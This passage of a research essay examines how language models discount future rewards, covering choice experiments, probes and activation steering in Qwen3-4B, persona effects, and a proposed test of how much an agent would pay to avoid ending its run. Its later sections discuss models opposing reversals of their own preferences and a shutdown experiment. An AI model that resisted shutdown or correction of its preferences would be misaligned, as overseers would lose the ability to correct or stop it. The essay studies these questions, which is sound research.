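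In 95–100% of cases, several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the two in the table, chose the only option that could pay out in time. The Claude models seem to have followed a simple rule of taking the six-month option for any period under ten years. These prompts test whether a model understands a deadline rather than how patient it is, since patient and impatient agents should both choose the option that arrives in time.

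The prompts without a stated period are better evidence about patience. An exponential discounter prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months if its discount factor is above about 0.84 per year. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the $100,000 in 81% of prompts and GPT-5.4 in 63%, and both always chose the ten-year option when it was worth more than $100,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the ten-year option 55% of the time overall, but it did so in 94% of prompts that listed that option second and only 17% of those that listed it first. A model with hardly any time preference can therefore average near one half.

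These choices also conflict with the questionnaire. With a k of 0.0025 per day, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should have taken the smaller sum, but it took the larger one in 97% of prompts. People tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and the model may do the same. If so, a k estimated from questions about less than $100 predicts its choices about much larger sums poorly.

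### Choices that no discount curve describes

Fitting a discount curve to a model's choices assumes that they roughly follow one. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues tested this assumption with sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the length of the delay and the percentage gain from waiting affected a model's probability of waiting. A discounter should require a larger gain for a longer delay, but Qwen3-4B accepted a smaller one. The results were generally disordered, and Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required a larger gain for longer delays, but the size of that gain depended on whether it reasoned before answering.

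*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions shift a model's time preference in the intended direction. In a series of questions, 12 models were offered either 20 cents in four weeks or a payment in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps. Each model had to name the first question on which it would wait. When prompted to be future-oriented or present-oriented, only two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, clearly shifted in the right direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when asked to be future-oriented.

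GPT-4o's answers to the same question were also scattered, which fits badly with the smooth hyperbola that Mazeika and colleagues found. The difference may come from the format, since one experiment collected many separate choices and the other a single number summarising eight choices. Two other models, grok-3 and Gemma, gave the same answer under every instruction, which is more likely to be a fixed response to the format than a stable time preference.

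DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini also answered patiently when the prompt told them to act as an AI agent. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models see themselves as future-oriented, but their test cannot show how future-oriented. The most patient answer it allows is to switch to the later sum as soon as the earlier one falls to 19 cents, and any model that discounts by 5% or less over three weeks would do that. An agent that discounts by 4% every three weeks would therefore give the same answer as one that discounts by 0.1%, even though the first gives a reward ten years away less than 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one and the second gives it 84%.

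### Finding and changing the preference inside a model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers to questionnaires. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text in 36 successive layers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that each read the activity at one layer, to distinguish short-term from long-term options. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99% of the time.

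A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To find where the model makes the choice, the researchers used two prompts that were identical except for one added sentence, which set a period of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. The researchers then copied activity from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying at early layers had little effect, but the effect grew between about layers 20 and 24 until it reversed the choice. Other experiments in the same work, with more prompts, also pointed to the part of layer 24 that moves information between words.

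The activity in these layers also placed time periods in order, from seconds to centuries. For periods of one to five years, however, the model's choices mostly followed the order of the options, so it had more information about time than its choices reflected. The same layers also carry information unrelated to time, since a probe there could tell with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of calculations contained an error.

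The researchers then tried to steer the model. They recorded its activity for 300 pairs of long-term and immediate choices, averaged the difference, and added a multiple of that average to the model's activity as it processed new prompts. On 20 new prompts, the strongest useful setting at layer 22 made the odds of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one about 3.4 times as high, based on the average probability of each word or word fragment. Stronger settings made the model's writing worse. Steering was much less effective at layer 26, even though the probe was most accurate there.

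In free text, steering in one direction produced plans about urgent problems, and steering in the other produced plans about strategy. Developers might eventually use this method to make an agent less concerned with the distant future without retraining it. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave tests on agents to future work. A change in the probability of an answer does not show that the model would make different trade-offs when it acts.

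### Whose preference is it?

The models may be reproducing human answers instead of expressing a time preference of their own. Even the default instructions in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire told the two Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old adult with a stable job. In Mazyaki and colleagues' test, a DeepSeek model first answered that it would rather wait than take 14 cents early. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had no use for money and had answered from a model of common human decision-making. Such explanations are weak evidence, because the Qwen models' reasoning had little to do with their choices.

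Changing the prompt while keeping the choices the same gives better evidence. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, questioned GPT in several languages. GPT was more patient in languages that let speakers refer to the future in the present tense than in languages that require a future form. In one version of the experiment, the 95% confidence intervals for its discount rate were 1.72 to 1.95 for the first group and 1.95 to 2.21 for the second. If GPT had a settled time preference, translating the question should not change it. Similarly, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini became more patient when given the role of finance minister and less patient when placed in a disaster.

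Training data could also explain why models resemble one another. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar values, and they suspect this is because the models are trained on much of the same text. But the models' questionnaire scores are too far from the control group's for them to be simply copying human behaviour. They may instead be repeating the advice people write down. For example, Qwen3-4B's remarks about inflation sound like financial advice, and Qwen3-8B's about recovery sound like a treatment leaflet.

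A preference copied from human writing can still guide action. A model that learned impatience this way and acted on it consistently would refuse to pay to reduce far-future risk. But the lack of consistency makes this hard to rely on. An agent that discounts steeply in one role and hardly at all in another has no single limit on what it would pay, and its operators may not know which role it will take on during a long task.

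### Paying now to avert a later loss

The money in these experiments was hypothetical, so the model could not spend what it won and lost nothing by waiting. The questions were also about gains, whereas shutdown is a loss. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tests for language models, includes delayed losses as well as delayed gains, but the losses are again hypothetical sums of money, and each model takes the test only once.

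A model's answers about money may also reflect uncertainty about whether a delayed payment will arrive. A model that discounts for that reason could still give up a lot to remove a danger to itself.

Other results in *Utility Engineering* relate more closely to the agent's own future. Models compared outcomes in which their own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not mean current models actively resist such changes. They also checked whether models follow their measured values when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences extend beyond forced choices, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, just as it gives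 up nothing by choosing a sum of money.

Experiments in which models act provide only some of the missing evidence. In the cooperation games of Abels and colleagues, a model that plans poorly can look impatient. Schlatter and colleagues did not design their shutdown experiment to measure how much models would give up to avoid a shutdown, or to test whether they would care about one further in the future.

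The formulas for exponential discounting and fixed episodes suggest a more direct test. An agent earns one point per step in a 1,000-step task and can spend points on permanent protection from a danger. Once the danger begins, each step has a 1% chance of ending the run for good. The table shows the most points that three kinds of agent would spend on protection at the start of the task, depending on when the danger begins.

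| Agent | Danger from the first step | Danger from step 501 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.8 points | practically nothing |
| γ = 0.99 | 50 points | about 0.3 points |
| No discounting within the episode | 901 points | about 400 points |

Offering protection from the immediate danger for 10 points would distinguish the first agent from the other two, and offering protection from the later danger for 1 point would distinguish the third. The agent would need either an initial stock of points to spend or the ability to go into debt. The researchers would also have to state the odds and the benefit of protection plainly, so that they did not mistake an arithmetic error for impatience.

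Even a high payment could reflect concern for either the agent's score or its own continuation, because the end of the run also ends the points. A second version of the task could stop the points but leave the agent running. If the agent paid as much to prevent that, its payment in the first version would be evidence of concern for its score, but not of any additional concern for its own continuation.
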